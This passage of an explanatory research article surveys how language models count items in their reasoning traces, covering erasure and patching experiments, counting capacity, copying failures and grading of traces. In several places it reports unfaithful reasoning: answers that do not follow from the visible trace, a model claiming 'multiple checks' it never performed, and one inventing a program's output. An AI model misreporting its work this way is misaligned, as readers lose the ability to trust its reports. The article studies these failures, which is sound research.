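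This is strong evidence that the answer depends on the trace, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret. Qwen's 1% accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing a number from 1 to 10. The model had never processed a long stretch of zeros in place of its reasoning, and this may have disrupted the answer in other ways. For example, the model might have treated the blank stretch as an empty list. The 1% therefore doesn't show that Qwen had formed no count while reading the passage.

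Erasing text also removes the information in it. *CRoS* (2026), a study of how to train models to reason more faithfully, notes that cutting out reasoning steps may change the answer because information is missing, and such a change doesn't show how the reasoning led to the answer. Blanking a whole trace removes the cities, any numbers beside them and any total the model has already stated, and the answer could depend on just one of these.

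A model might simply copy a total stated in its chain of thought. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested for this kind of copying by giving models worked solutions to mathematics problems that were correct except for the final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time. Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B about 1%. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that models often copied a wrong final value inserted into their traces. Cutting off the end of a trace usually did less damage.

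Garcia also found that corrupting the last third of each solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solution ended by stating the answer. When he removed only that statement, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. A model that depends on the last sentence of its trace could therefore appear to depend on the whole list.

The bullet lists largely avoid this problem. The prompt told the models to write only the records and then the total, so a list in the required format had no earlier total to copy. Blanking the list still reduced Qwen's score from 100 to 12 and Gemma's from 79 to 30. These results are better evidence that a model gets its total from the items it has listed. Blanking the original records also lowered scores somewhat, which it did not do with thinking traces. Perhaps the models drew partly on the passage because the bullet lists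 contained no written number, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

The small transformer's 59 correct answers with its trace blanked may have come from the length of the trace. Each listed character adds exactly two tokens, and blanking the trace leaves every position in place, so the distance between the input and the answer still depends on the count. Direct counting is unlikely to explain these answers, because a separate model that Shan and colleagues trained to answer directly levelled off at 21%.

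This cue could also explain why the total was readable from a finished list long before the small model could write the list reliably. After 400 training steps, the model wrote an exact trace only 2% of the time and gave the right total 12% of the time. But when the researchers supplied a correct trace, they could identify the total from the hidden state at the answer position for all 100 test inputs. Trace length is a less exact guide to the count in the larger models because city names vary in length.

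### Swapping the state behind the answer

Shan and colleagues also patched the hidden state at the position just before the number. For example, if the model had correctly counted four records in one prompt and seven in another, they copied the state from the seven-record run into the four-record run, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer became 7. Patching the last layer changed the answer to the other prompt's count in 39 of 40 trials for Qwen and 36 of 40 for Gemma.

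This is weaker evidence than it appears. The state at the last layer goes straight to the model's output stage, so copying it should normally copy the answer, however the model arrived at it. The same patch worked about as well on direct answers, at 95.8% for Qwen and 100% for Gemma. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the patch doesn't separate a count from the code for writing a numeral.

Dai and Fan found evidence that counting is hard to distinguish from copying or looking up a number at the point where the model answers. They identified the part of the final state that carries the answer. Moving this part to another prompt carried the answer with it, and the model lost the answer when it was removed. But the part took shape at almost the same depth when the model was only copying or looking up a number it had been given. It seems to be a general channel for producing numbers, which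 the model also uses for counts.

Writing the list leaves the model with a final state that depends less on what it was counting. Shan and colleagues averaged the final states for each total on lists of cities, then used these averages to identify the totals for passages about flowers. For direct answers, the change of topic lowered the accuracy of this identification by 17 percentage points in Qwen and 15 in Gemma. After a trace, it lowered accuracy by 2 points in Qwen and not at all in Gemma.

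Together, the patching and erasure results support a simple account in which information passes from the written items to the answer position, where it becomes a number. Patching shows only that the number is at the answer position by the end, so the evidence that it came from the written items is from the erasures.

### Changing a written step

Changing a step leaves the rest of the trace intact, so it avoids some of the problems with blanking. Changing a 5 to a 6 partway through a running count should make the final total one too high if the model reads its total from the count, and should have no effect on the total if the model doesn't use the count.

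Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built a small version of this test. They trained three-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers start again at 0 after 96. Each example had a question, one written step and an answer, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

They then replaced the 18 with 40. A model that uses the written step should now answer 40 − 19 = 21, while one that skips the step and works from the question should still answer 96.

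A model can get the right answer on correct training examples either by using the written step or by working directly from the question, so training could have produced either method. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on clean data followed the written step. They attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since the written step leaves one operation to do and the question requires two. When they added random errors to the written steps in the training data, models kept following the steps until the error rate passed a critical level. Above that level, the models increasingly ignored the steps and worked from the question.

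A similar preference could explain why models read their answer from a written count, since copying the last number in a numbered list is much easier than counting the items again. The result also suggests that a model may learn to disregard its own count if many training traces contain miscounts but end with the right answer. These were very small models with a single written step, so both ideas still need to be tested in large models.

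There is some evidence that models use written numbers in longer calculations. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that replacing intermediate results on two tasks often changed the final answer accordingly. The same study found that compressing the intermediate results into tokens that aren't readable text did no obvious harm. The model's ability to store a value and use it later seems to be what matters, and ordinary digits are one way to store it.

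Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran an experiment closer to corrupting a written count. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. One task was object counting, from a collection of hard reasoning problems. Altering a number led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in only 16.2% of object-counting cases, compared with 64.5% on multistep arithmetic. Altering the wording of a step, for instance by confidently asserting a wrong answer, misled the model on object counting about 24% of the time.

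This need not conflict with the erasure results, which showed a very strong dependence on the trace, because the two tests allow the model to do different things. Shan and colleagues removed the whole trace and asked for the total immediately. Jia and Mu's model still had the question and could write more steps, so it could notice the error or count again before answering. Its answer might then depend entirely on the new text. Many numbers in a counting trace also have no effect on the total. If a model has numbered its list wrongly but adds up the items from the question, changing a label won't change the total.

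Jia and Mu found that, across all their tasks, models followed altered steps more often when the questions were hard for them. A model that can count four objects directly may still depend on its written trace to count forty. We should therefore expect corrupted counts to cause more errors on long lists. A direct test would change one running total in the traces for lists of different lengths, then check whether the final count shifts by the same amount.

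Even that test may not distinguish a model that notices a false count and corrects it from one that never read the count, since both will give the right answer. Whether a model follows every written mistake is therefore a poor measure of how carefully it counts. *CRoS* reports a related problem in training. Models rewarded for changing their answers after an inserted error corrected themselves less than models rewarded only for correct answers, and 31% of their steps were exploratory, compared with 80%.

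### A trace can determine the answer and still mislead

These experiments test whether the written text affects the answer, not whether the text correctly describes how the model produced that answer. Jia and Mu distinguish these two questions, and their method addresses only the first.

At each step of a count, a model computes the letter and its number in a forward pass and writes only the result, such as "r (2)". It might get that result by comparing the letter with the target, as the trace suggests. Or it might use a memorized count of three r's in "strawberry" and place the numbers so that the list ends at 3. The final answer could be copied from the written 3 in both cases, so blanking the trace would have the same effect. The trace would be an accurate record of counting only in the first case.

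A wrong entry can also change the total even when the trace doesn't show why the model made the error. For example, when ChatGPT counted the e's in the Declaration of Independence, it wrote zero for "powers", which lowered the sum of its entries by one. Its final total didn't match that sum, so the model didn't faithfully read its answer from the list.

The patching experiments on unfinished lists show a subtler mismatch. When Shan and colleagues patched a model to make it skip ahead, a reader would have seen an ordinary list with one record missing, but nothing to show that the patch had moved the model's internal place in the list.

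Readers can still check a written count against the input and find the missing record or the letter with the wrong number, whatever caused the mistake. This is an advantage over a direct answer. A sentence such as "I checked the list again" is harder to verify, because a model can write it without going back to the items. In the Gemma-4-E2B trial, Xue and colleagues saw attention move through the letters a second time during the recheck. This evidence, which the text alone could not provide, supports the model's description of what it was doing in that trial.

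## When does writing things out fail to help?

Writing out a count helps least when the list looks easy, with the same symbol repeated many times. Dai and Fan gave models rows such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of a's as a single integer. They started with one item and added one at a time, usually asking once at each length, with tools off and a limit of 8,192 output tokens. They tested 205 models, ranging up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Many can answer with or without reasoning, so there were 296 scans in all.

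### Finding the point where a model loses count

Each scan produces a string of right and wrong answers. The first mistake is a poor guide to a model's limit, because in 284 of the 296 scans the model was right again at some greater length. Dai and Fan instead look for the best place to cut the record in two. Suppose a scan covers n lengths, and the model is right at c₁ of the first k and at c₂ of the rest. With p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), the log-likelihood of a cut after length k is

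ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

The counting capacity is the k that maximizes ℓ(k), provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. Splitting the scan at k must also improve the log-likelihood by more than ln n over using a single accuracy rate for the whole scan. If a model is right at 48 of the first 50 lengths and 5 of the next 50, splitting at 50 improves the log-likelihood by about 44, far more than the required ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

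A model gets no credit for estimating a count roughly. Dai and Fan calculate that a model guessing among four values around the true count would have less than one chance in a thousand of appearing to count reliably across a stretch of 49 lengths.

Among scans that the output limit did not cut short, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Accuracy typically falls from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity, so a model with a capacity of 300 goes from mostly right to mostly wrong within about 30 items. Newer models do not always have higher capacities. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620, but Opus 4.8 reached only 133 with reasoning off and 109 with it on.

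The separator between items also affects how many a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Repeated scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences in capacity mean little.

### Turning reasoning on

Dai and Fan could confirm from the token counts that the reasoning switch worked for 77 models. Among these, the median change in capacity with reasoning on was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens. Individual models varied widely. The table shows some of them, with results from a second run that quadrupled the output limit for models that had reached it.

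| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, fourfold limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 | at least 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 36 | at least 96 | 121 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 28 | not rerun |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 | not rerun |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 382 | 290 | not rerun |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 580 | 620 | not rerun |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | at least 41 | at least 40 |

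Seven models, six of them from DeepSeek, increased their capacity by more than half. With reasoning off, all seven had capacities of only 10 to 36 items. This suggests that a trace gives a model a second way to count, with its own limit. A method that works up to 80 items would help a model that can count only 12 a lot, but not one that can already count 380.

Dai and Fan saw the same variety in six open-weight models they examined more closely, one of which, Llama 3.3 70B, has no reasoning mode. Reasoning raised capacity by 64% and 113% in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which listed the items again in their traces with regular subtotals. It made no difference to Muse Glimmer 30B or Qwen3.6-35B, and it lowered capacity by 40% in Gemma 4 26B. In its traces, Gemma listed the items, rejected the total, recounted in groups and continued until it hit the output limit.

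The output limit therefore explains some of the failures, but probably not the small median change. Sixteen of the 77 models had run out of tokens, and raising the limit fourfold moved the median change only from zero to one item. Ten of the sixteen still have no firm upper limit. In some trials, eight of those ten used all 32,768 tokens on rows of roughly 40 to 100 items, far more than they needed to write each item once.

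Switching reasoning on or off also doesn't cleanly separate written counting from direct answers. With reasoning off, some models counted in their visible replies despite the instruction to give only an integer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the required format in 51% of its replies across both settings, so its capacity of 320 with reasoning off isn't a measure of direct answers. With reasoning on, some traces contained no item-by-item count. The median of zero therefore measures the effect of switching reasoning on, and a careful numbered list might do better.

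### A note that points nowhere

Dai and Fan argue that a written note helps only if the model can tie it to an identifiable place in the input. In a trace that begins "a 1, a 2, a 3", the entry "a 37" doesn't show which a in the input it stands for. The trace records how many entries the model has written, but not whether any a's are left to count. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in marking passages of text. To point to one "the" among many, a model has to specify which occurrence it is, which requires counting.

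Models often seem to copy by matching the last few tokens they wrote to the same tokens in the prompt, then writing whatever came next. This works well when each short stretch of text occurs only once. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested copying on sequences made by repeating blocks of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000 and changing some symbols at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all copied less accurately when more of the blocks remained identical.

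When a model copies a row of a's, losing its place does no harm at first, because the next symbol is always another a. The difficulty is stopping at the right point. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes ran far past the end of long repetitive ones, or stopped early. They also proved that transformers must fail in this way if their only information about position is an adjustment to attention that levels off with distance. Because these models round their sums, one more a eventually leaves the prediction for the next token exactly the same, so a model that correctly writes the last a will keep writing more. The proof doesn't cover rotary position encoding, which most current models use, but small models that Guo and colleagues trained with it also failed on long strings of a single repeated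 symbol.

Dai and Fan tested copying by having models pass the row of a's unchanged to a software tool. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 items exactly, then began to drop 50 to 200 at a time. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 exactly, then began repeating items, which made some copies as many as 475 items too long. Copying errors could therefore make a written count of several hundred items wrong, even if every number in it followed correctly from the last.

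Dai and Fan say that copying lets the model refer back to the input at every token, but a written enumeration is also a kind of copy, so this doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 loses count at 89. A model that can copy 448 a's must have some way of stopping at the right one, and it would have the total if it could number them as it went. One possible reason enumeration fails sooner is that inserting a number after each a increases the distance between each new a and its original, whereas in a plain copy that distance stays the same. Neither copying test checks this.

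### Tasks with a readable history

If the explanation is right, reasoning should help on long tasks whose steps a model can find again in the text. Dai and Fan tried several such tasks, including one where the model started from a number and applied a list of additions and subtractions, which requires a running total just as counting does. Claude Sonnet 5 was still accurate after 320 updates. It also followed a chain of about 300 links, each pointing from one word to another. The number of sequential steps alone therefore doesn't explain why it failed to count 89 a's.

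One experiment compared models with reasoning on and off in an object-tracking task. Four objects start in four places, the prompt lists a series of swaps such as "Swap the objects in B and C", and the model has to give the final place of one object. Reasoning let 12 of 13 models track more swaps, with a median increase across all 13 of a factor of 4.6. GPT-5.2 went from four swaps to at least 700. In the same 13 models, reasoning raised counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07.

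The factor of 4.6 is rough (95% interval 2.5 to 59) because many scans did not reach a clear limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model with a clear limit in both modes, and it tracked 46 swaps in each.

The swaps also show that the steps don't all have to be different. Four places form only six pairs, so a list of 300 swaps uses each pair about 50 times on average. The order of the neighbouring swaps can still identify a point in the list. Four consecutive swaps can form 6⁴ = 1,296 different sequences, so most short stretches will be unique or nearly so. In a row of a's, by contrast, every stretch of the same length is identical.

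Dai and Fan then altered a model's internal record of the task to see whether reasoning could repair it. They used the same patch that had carried a running count from one row of items to another. When the models answered directly, the total continued exactly from the other row's count in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b.

The same method could also make Gemma misplace an object after two swaps, although Gemma could still report what the swaps were. With reasoning turned on, Gemma gave the object's true location in 38 of 40 cases where the method had changed its direct answer. One of the other two replies ran out of tokens. Gemma's traces restated the starting positions and applied both swaps again, so it rebuilt the correct state from the text.

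This is good evidence that a trace can override a faulty internal state when the input contains a readable history. But it comes from one model and very short histories, and Dai and Fan did not repeat the test for counting. The claim that reasoning could not repair an altered count is based on the small effect of reasoning on counting capacity.

### Why city records are different

Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing from writing on one task and a great deal on another. It could count 25 a's with reasoning off and 28 with it on. On Shan and colleagues' city records, it failed every direct test with ten records, but its counts were near-perfect when it wrote the records out.

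This is partly because each city name in the list pointed to only one record. Writing things out also had much more room to help with the records, because ten records scattered through 10,000 tokens are hard to find all at once, while twenty-five a's fill about a line of text and are easy to count directly. Shan and colleagues' main tests also stopped at 20 records, well short of the lengths at which many models lose count of a's.

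Xue and colleagues found large benefits with sequences that had only two target letters, so the items were far from unique. Their traces for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, like the Gemma-4-E2B example, show attention moving through the letters in order. A mixed sequence such as "E, H, H, E, H" contains short patterns that could help a model keep its place. The models also only had to say which letter was more common, so they could miss a letter or two and still be right.

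Models can fail to copy a long list even when its items are distinct. In *SepSeq* (2026), a version of Qwen3-30B copied lists of up to 256 random decimal numbers without error. Its accuracy fell to 14% on lists of 257 to 512 numbers and to zero on longer ones. Few of the numbers would have been identical, so repetition alone can't explain the failures. We should expect written counts of distinct records to fail on long enough lists too, though probably at greater lengths than counts of a's.

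### Could repetition itself be the problem?

Long repetition can also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to keeping its place. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, studied why models sometimes produce unrelated text when asked to repeat one word. Models normally give the first token of a text an unusually large share of attention, and long repetitions disturb the circuit responsible. A trace full of a's could trigger the same fault.

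Dai and Fan's rows alternate a's with commas, so they are not runs of a single token. The six open-weight models also did badly when the researchers mixed the target symbol with others. They answered correctly only 10% to 48% of the time at counts well within their capacities, so repetition is not the only source of difficulty. But the models answered directly in that test, without reasoning, so it can't show whether repetition disrupts reasoning traces.

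Regrouping may be a bigger problem for written counts, since the model has to copy exactly the right number of identical items into each group. This can make matters worse, as when Gemma used up its output recounting in groups.

A model can also complete its list and still give the wrong total. *From Seeing to Reporting* tested models on images. The stated total generally matched the list when all the objects were of one kind, even when the images averaged 44 objects. The large mismatches appeared in images with about 164 objects of several kinds. These models had found the objects, so identifiable places would not have solved the problem.

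### Adding landmarks

A person counting a row of a's on paper can tick off each one. A language model can add text only after the prompt, so it can't mark the items it has counted. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) gives models that work with images a tool for tagging objects as they count. The tags make a visible record, but a model can place many of them before seeing any of the tags, so they don't prove that it inspected the objects one by one.

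The most direct evidence for text comes from Hasani and colleagues' tests on lists of identical words. Writing out steps barely helped GPT-4o count these lists until dividers split them into parts. The dividers gave the model places to attach its partial counts, as Dai and Fan's explanation predicts. They also made each part short enough to count internally, which could account for much of the gain.

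Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, tested labels more thoroughly on small models. The models read a whole string of ones and zeros and then wrote, for each digit, whether the number of ones up to that digit was odd or even. They were trained on strings of 10 to 20 digits and tested on strings of up to 60. Without labels, writing out the steps was hardly better than answering directly on the longer strings. Ebrahimi and colleagues then put a random word before each digit and the same word before the matching written step. With these labels, the pretrained model BLOOMZ-560M was accurate on strings of up to 60 digits.

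The model needed labels that were unique and that matched between the input and the trace. Putting the same "#" before every digit did not help, so the extra tokens were not the reason the labels worked. Unique words did not help when the trace used different words from the input, so making the digits distinct was not enough. A repeating cycle of ten colours also failed, because each colour marked several positions. Pretraining mattered too, as the labels did not help when the researchers trained the same model from scratch.

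Consecutive numbers failed as labels in that experiment, perhaps because the model had never seen labels above 20 in training. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, had more success when they prompted three larger pretrained models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to use numbered markers on logic and reordering problems. The markers generally improved accuracy, especially on longer problems. But numbers would give away the answer in a counting test, because the last item's label would be the count. Random words would avoid this, but none of these studies tried them on a long row of identical items with a current model.

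Kraus and colleagues also found a kind of trace that works without matching each step to a place in the string. To decide whether a string has an odd number of ones, the model alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has written one more mark than there are ones, and the last mark is the answer. For "1101", it writes "even, odd, even, odd". Small models trained on strings of up to 30 symbols could do this for strings twice as long. A model that can compare two quantities precisely therefore doesn't strictly need an identifiable place for each step, but models seem to lack that precision on long rows.

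Another approach is to change how the model represents position. Ordinary models have some information about where tokens are, but they can't easily use it to find a token by its position. In *The Position Curse* (2026), models that counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly still had trouble retrieving an item by its position. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column, using line breaks to mark the rows. When the copy is on the line below the original, the model only has to look up the same column in the line above. One-layer models trained this way copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in their training. Adding line breaks to an ordinary chatbot's prompt would not have the same effect, because the chatbot's architecture doesn't assign columns.

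Guo and colleagues' design labels each token's position with the remainders left when its distance from a marker at the start of the text is divided by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Every distance from 0 to 5,004 has a different set of remainders, since 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. Small models with this design copied even completely repetitive strings almost perfectly up to about that length. Beyond it, where the labels start to repeat, their accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings dropped sharply.

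## Where do errors enter a written count?

A wrong total doesn't reveal which part of the count failed, so a reader has to check the entries one by one. A mistake on a single entry is a step error. Skipping a target makes the total one too low, while repeating or inventing one makes it one too high. The difference between the stated total and the true count is therefore

(extra targets) − (missed targets) + (slips in the running number) + (mismatch at the end).

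Extra targets include repeats, items the model made up, and non-targets it counted by mistake. The mismatch at the end is the difference between the total the model states and the number its list reached. If these terms cancel, the total is right even though the list is wrong.

### Finding the items

A model has to split its input into the right units before it can count them, and it can get a letter's position wrong. Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* (2025) describes a test in which chatbots had to write a paragraph where the second letters of the sentences spelled "CODE". DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used the first letters but wrote that they were the second.

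Skipping seems to be the most common error when there are many items, at least in images. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to tag 28.7 of every 100 objects in crowded pictures and tagged 1.8 twice. The smaller Gemini Flash-Lite skipped 38.1 and repeated 4.4. Both could point accurately. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5 mini pointed much less precisely, and the models with this problem also placed 32 to 53 tags per 100 objects that matched no object.

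Lists made from text can be much cleaner. Shan and colleagues collected 300 unnumbered bullet lists from each model and strictly checked their items, order, format and total. Qwen3-8B passed on 297 lists and Gemma-4-E4B on 229. The passages contained 1,650 records, and their parser found 1,652 items in Qwen's lists and 1,595 in Gemma's. Qwen must therefore have repeated or invented at least two items. Gemma probably left out records more often than it added them, although the parser may also have missed some of its lines.

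A model can also keep listing items when nothing is left to find. When Qwen3-32B ran out of tokens on 100,000-token passages that contained only one record, it was usually repeating phrases, but in three of the 12 traces it was still listing years and scores, paragraph numbers or supposed records.

It isn't always clear whether a model has invented an item. Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, count in writing, and its errors still grew with the length of the list. In one example, it reported seven 2s in an array that has six. The trace contains three 2s in a row, a run that appears nowhere in the array, so the researchers marked the third as invented.

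This trace makes more sense if the model skipped only numbers other than 2. After the second 2, the array continues 7, 4, 4, 6, 1, 2, 6, 2, 2, while the trace continues 6, 2, 2, 2. If the model skipped the 7, both 4s, the 1 and the second 6, every 2 in the trace matches one in the array. The printed trace has six 2s, which is the correct number. The paper leaves out a few lines of the trace near the end, where the array has only a 3 and two 7s. Unless the model added a 2 there, it listed the right number of 2s and got the total wrong.

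### Judging a match and adding one

ChatGPT made several kinds of error when it counted the e's in the Declaration of Independence. Its list left out six of the first sixteen words, but this did not affect the count because "in", "of", "human", "it", "for" and "to" contain no e. Language Log found ten words listed with the wrong number of e's. Eight of the numbers were one too high, such as two e's for "causes", and two were one too low. Since the list added up to 55, ChatGPT must also have missed one more e, probably in another word that it left out. It then gave the total as 56. In the formula above, this gives 8 − 3 + 0 + 1 = 6, the difference between 56 and the true count of 50.

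*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) identifies where errors can enter step-by-step solutions. In a chain of additions, a model may take the wrong number from the question, miscopy its last result or add incorrectly. A written count can go wrong in similar ways. If a model writes "r (4)" right after "r (2)", it may have misread the 2 as a 3 or added 2 instead of 1, and the text is the same in both cases.

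Dai and Fan found a much larger slip on rows longer than Gemini 3.7 Flash could reliably count, where 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. To see whether the model lost the hundred while writing the digits of its answer, they also asked for the number in words and as separate digits. The answer was still exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors with words and 42 of 58 with separate digits, so the loss probably came earlier. The model may have advanced its running number wrongly, or it may have skipped a block of items, as it did when it only had to copy the row.

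### What goes wrong in long counts

Dai and Fan also studied the traces behind wrong answers in their main test, where models count rows of identical items. They sampled up to 16 stored traces from each of 117 models run with reasoning on, spread evenly over the lengths tested. With help from a language model, they sorted the 697 that ended in wrong answers by type of failure, counting each trace once.

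| Failure | What happens in the trace | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer comes first | The model names a number before counting, and every check agrees with it | 57 |
| No visible work | The model describes how to count but does not count | 47 |
| Faulty copy | The model copies the row inaccurately and counts its copy | 26 |
| Running past the end | The model keeps numbering after the last item | 96 |
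| Stopping at a round number | The model ends its list at a round total | 125 |
| Wrong last group | The model handles the full groups correctly but gets the size of the last one wrong | 95 |
| Formula with a guess | The model uses a valid formula but never measures the number it puts in | 56 |
| Endless rechecking | The model recounts until it reaches the output limit | 140 |
| Missing answer | The model works out a number but does not give it in the reply | 55 |

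Models had major difficulty stopping at the end of the row. In 221 traces, the count either ran past the end or stopped at a round number. One model listed items up to 1,000, then wrote that this had been a simulation and that it still needed to count the actual string.

In 434 of the 697 traces (62%), the answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. Some providers store only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out part of the count, so in some of these traces the answer may have followed from the full reasoning. The frequencies depend on which models and lengths Dai and Fan sampled, so they don't show how common each failure is in everyday use.

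In an older example, Gemma 2 2B gave an answer without counting. Yehudai and colleagues asked it how many 1s were in an array. It wrote a Python program that used a valid way to count them, but it could not run the program, so it wrote "Output" and made up an answer of 10. The researchers give the correct answer as 11, but the array they print contains 12 ones, so 10 is wrong either way.

### How small errors add up

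The (1 − γ)^N estimate of a count's accuracy leaves out failures that have nothing to do with the number of items. Shan and colleagues' full formula includes them:

p = (1 − α)(1 − γ)^N,

where p is the chance of a correct count, N is the number of items, γ is the chance of failing on any one of them and α is the chance of one of these other failures. The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that errors never cancel.

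With α = 0 and γ = 0.01, the model has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of counting 20 items correctly and about a 37% chance of counting 100 correctly. To count 100 items correctly 95% of the time, it would need a γ of about 0.0005, or one error in 2,000 steps.

Shan and colleagues chose one α and a γ for each passage length so that the formula matched the models' final answers. They did not measure γ by checking each step. They then left out one count at a time and predicted it from the others. For the median accuracy of their 12 groups of models, the typical prediction error was 3.6 percentage points. For individual groups, it ranged from about 2 to 12 points. They point out that a good fit doesn't show that steps fail independently. The fit was also poor for longer texts. When they used passages of up to 20,000 tokens to predict results at 25,000 to 100,000, the typical error was at least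 44 points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma-4-31B.

The bullet lists allow a rough check against actual items. Gemma's lists were 55 items short of 1,650, or 3.3%. Each list covered 1 to 10 records, so if every record independently had a 3.3% chance of being left out, about 83% of the lists would have been complete. Only 76% passed the strict check. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because a list could also fail for its format, order or total, and any repeated items would have hidden some omissions.

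The formula underestimates accuracy when errors cancel. A model that skips one city and repeats another still gets the right total. The formula also underestimates accuracy when errors cluster. Suppose 1% of all steps fail, but all the failures occur in the 10% of traces where the model loses its place. At least 90% of 100-item counts would then be correct, compared with 37% if the errors were independent.

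The chance of failure may also change during a count. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested whether models could trace paths in images, and measured how often the first k steps were all correct. The models mostly went wrong at the very start, whereas with a constant γ the share of traces still correct would have fallen by the same proportion at every step.

For rows of identical items, a constant γ predicts the wrong shape for the accuracy curve. If α = 0, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall from 80% to 20% over a range twice the counting capacity, whatever the value of γ. For a model with a capacity of 100 items, the fall would take about 200 items. Dai and Fan found that it typically takes only about a tenth of the capacity, or 10 items for this model, so something other than a small, constant risk of error must set the limit.

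### What rechecking catches

A model can recheck its list after finishing it. If a recheck caught half of all step errors and added none, it would reduce the error rate per step, γ, from 0.01 to 0.005 and raise accuracy on 100 items from 37% to 61%. But which errors a recheck can catch depends on what the model compares the list with.

A reader of Language Log posted a DeepSeek trace in which the model spelled "strawberry" letter by letter and found r's at positions 3, 8 and 9. The model then "recounted" by listing the same three positions. Its answer was correct, but this kind of recheck can only catch a disagreement between the list and the total, like ChatGPT's 55 and 56. It would miss an r that the model had left out when spelling the word. To find a skipped item, a model has to return to the input, as Gemma-4-E2B seems to have done in the trial where Xue and colleagues saw its attention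 move through the letters a second time.

Several checks are no better than one if they all depend on the same guess. In the 57 traces where the model named a number first, even supposedly different methods confirmed it. Another model, given 37 items, wrote that it had performed "multiple checks" and arrived at 36, but its trace contained no counting. Some models used the correct rule that the number of items is the number of commas plus one, but this doesn't help a model that has only guessed the number of commas.

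Models don't always make their lists match the count they would give directly. In *Give the Model a Finger*, the number of tags matched the model's direct answer on only 10% to 53% of crowded images. Few models placed a second round of tags. Flash-Lite did so on 17.2% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 46.7%. The lack of second rounds may help explain why so many objects stayed untagged.

A model can also go wrong by repeatedly rechecking its count. Dai and Fan describe traces in which the model reached the correct count, then abandoned it and started again. Writing each item once would take three or four tokens, but six model settings they examined used between 9 and 230 tokens per item, even on rows the models could count. When rows slightly exceeded one model's counting capacity, its median use rose from 1,400 tokens to 21,000.

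More checking was not associated with better answers on these long rows. On rows beyond the models' capacities, the median trace used about 2,100 tokens when the answer was correct, 2,700 when it was a wrong number, and 6,400 when the model gave no number. Harder rows may both take more tokens and cause more failures, so these figures don't show that rechecking made answers worse.

### Scoring a trace item by item

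To find where a count failed, a grader has to score the list separately from the total. It must first extract the items without using the correct count or the model's answer, since either could influence what it accepts as an item. Shan and colleagues' parser for thinking traces uses neither. It looks for the longest run of items numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and treats a new "1" as the start of another attempt. If the model repeats a record under a new number, the parser keeps the repeat. It uses a later recap only if there is no numbered run, or if the recap repeats the whole run and adds a record.

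The grader then matches each entry to an item in the input. An item with no entry is an omission, and an entry with no item of its own is a repeat or an invention. Two standard measures summarize the result. Precision is the share of entries that match an item, and recall is the share of items that have an entry. Their combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a passage mentions ten cities and the model lists nine of them plus one it invented, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. The list still has ten entries, so the total is right.

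In *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting*, Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on videos more than 30 minutes long, scoring 858 listing questions by F1 and 841 counting questions by exact accuracy. Across the models, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.69. GPT-5 came first in listing but third in counting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came sixth in listing and first in counting. This suggests that a model can get totals right without making equally good lists. But the listing and counting questions were different, so these results can't show that a model gave a right total with a wrong list in any one answer.

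Dai and Fan provide more direct evidence from the traces of 80 correct answers on rows longer than the model's capacity. Thirty of the traces showed no item-by-item count. In one, the model stopped its tally at 93 and then answered 198, which was correct, so checking only the total would not have revealed the incomplete count.

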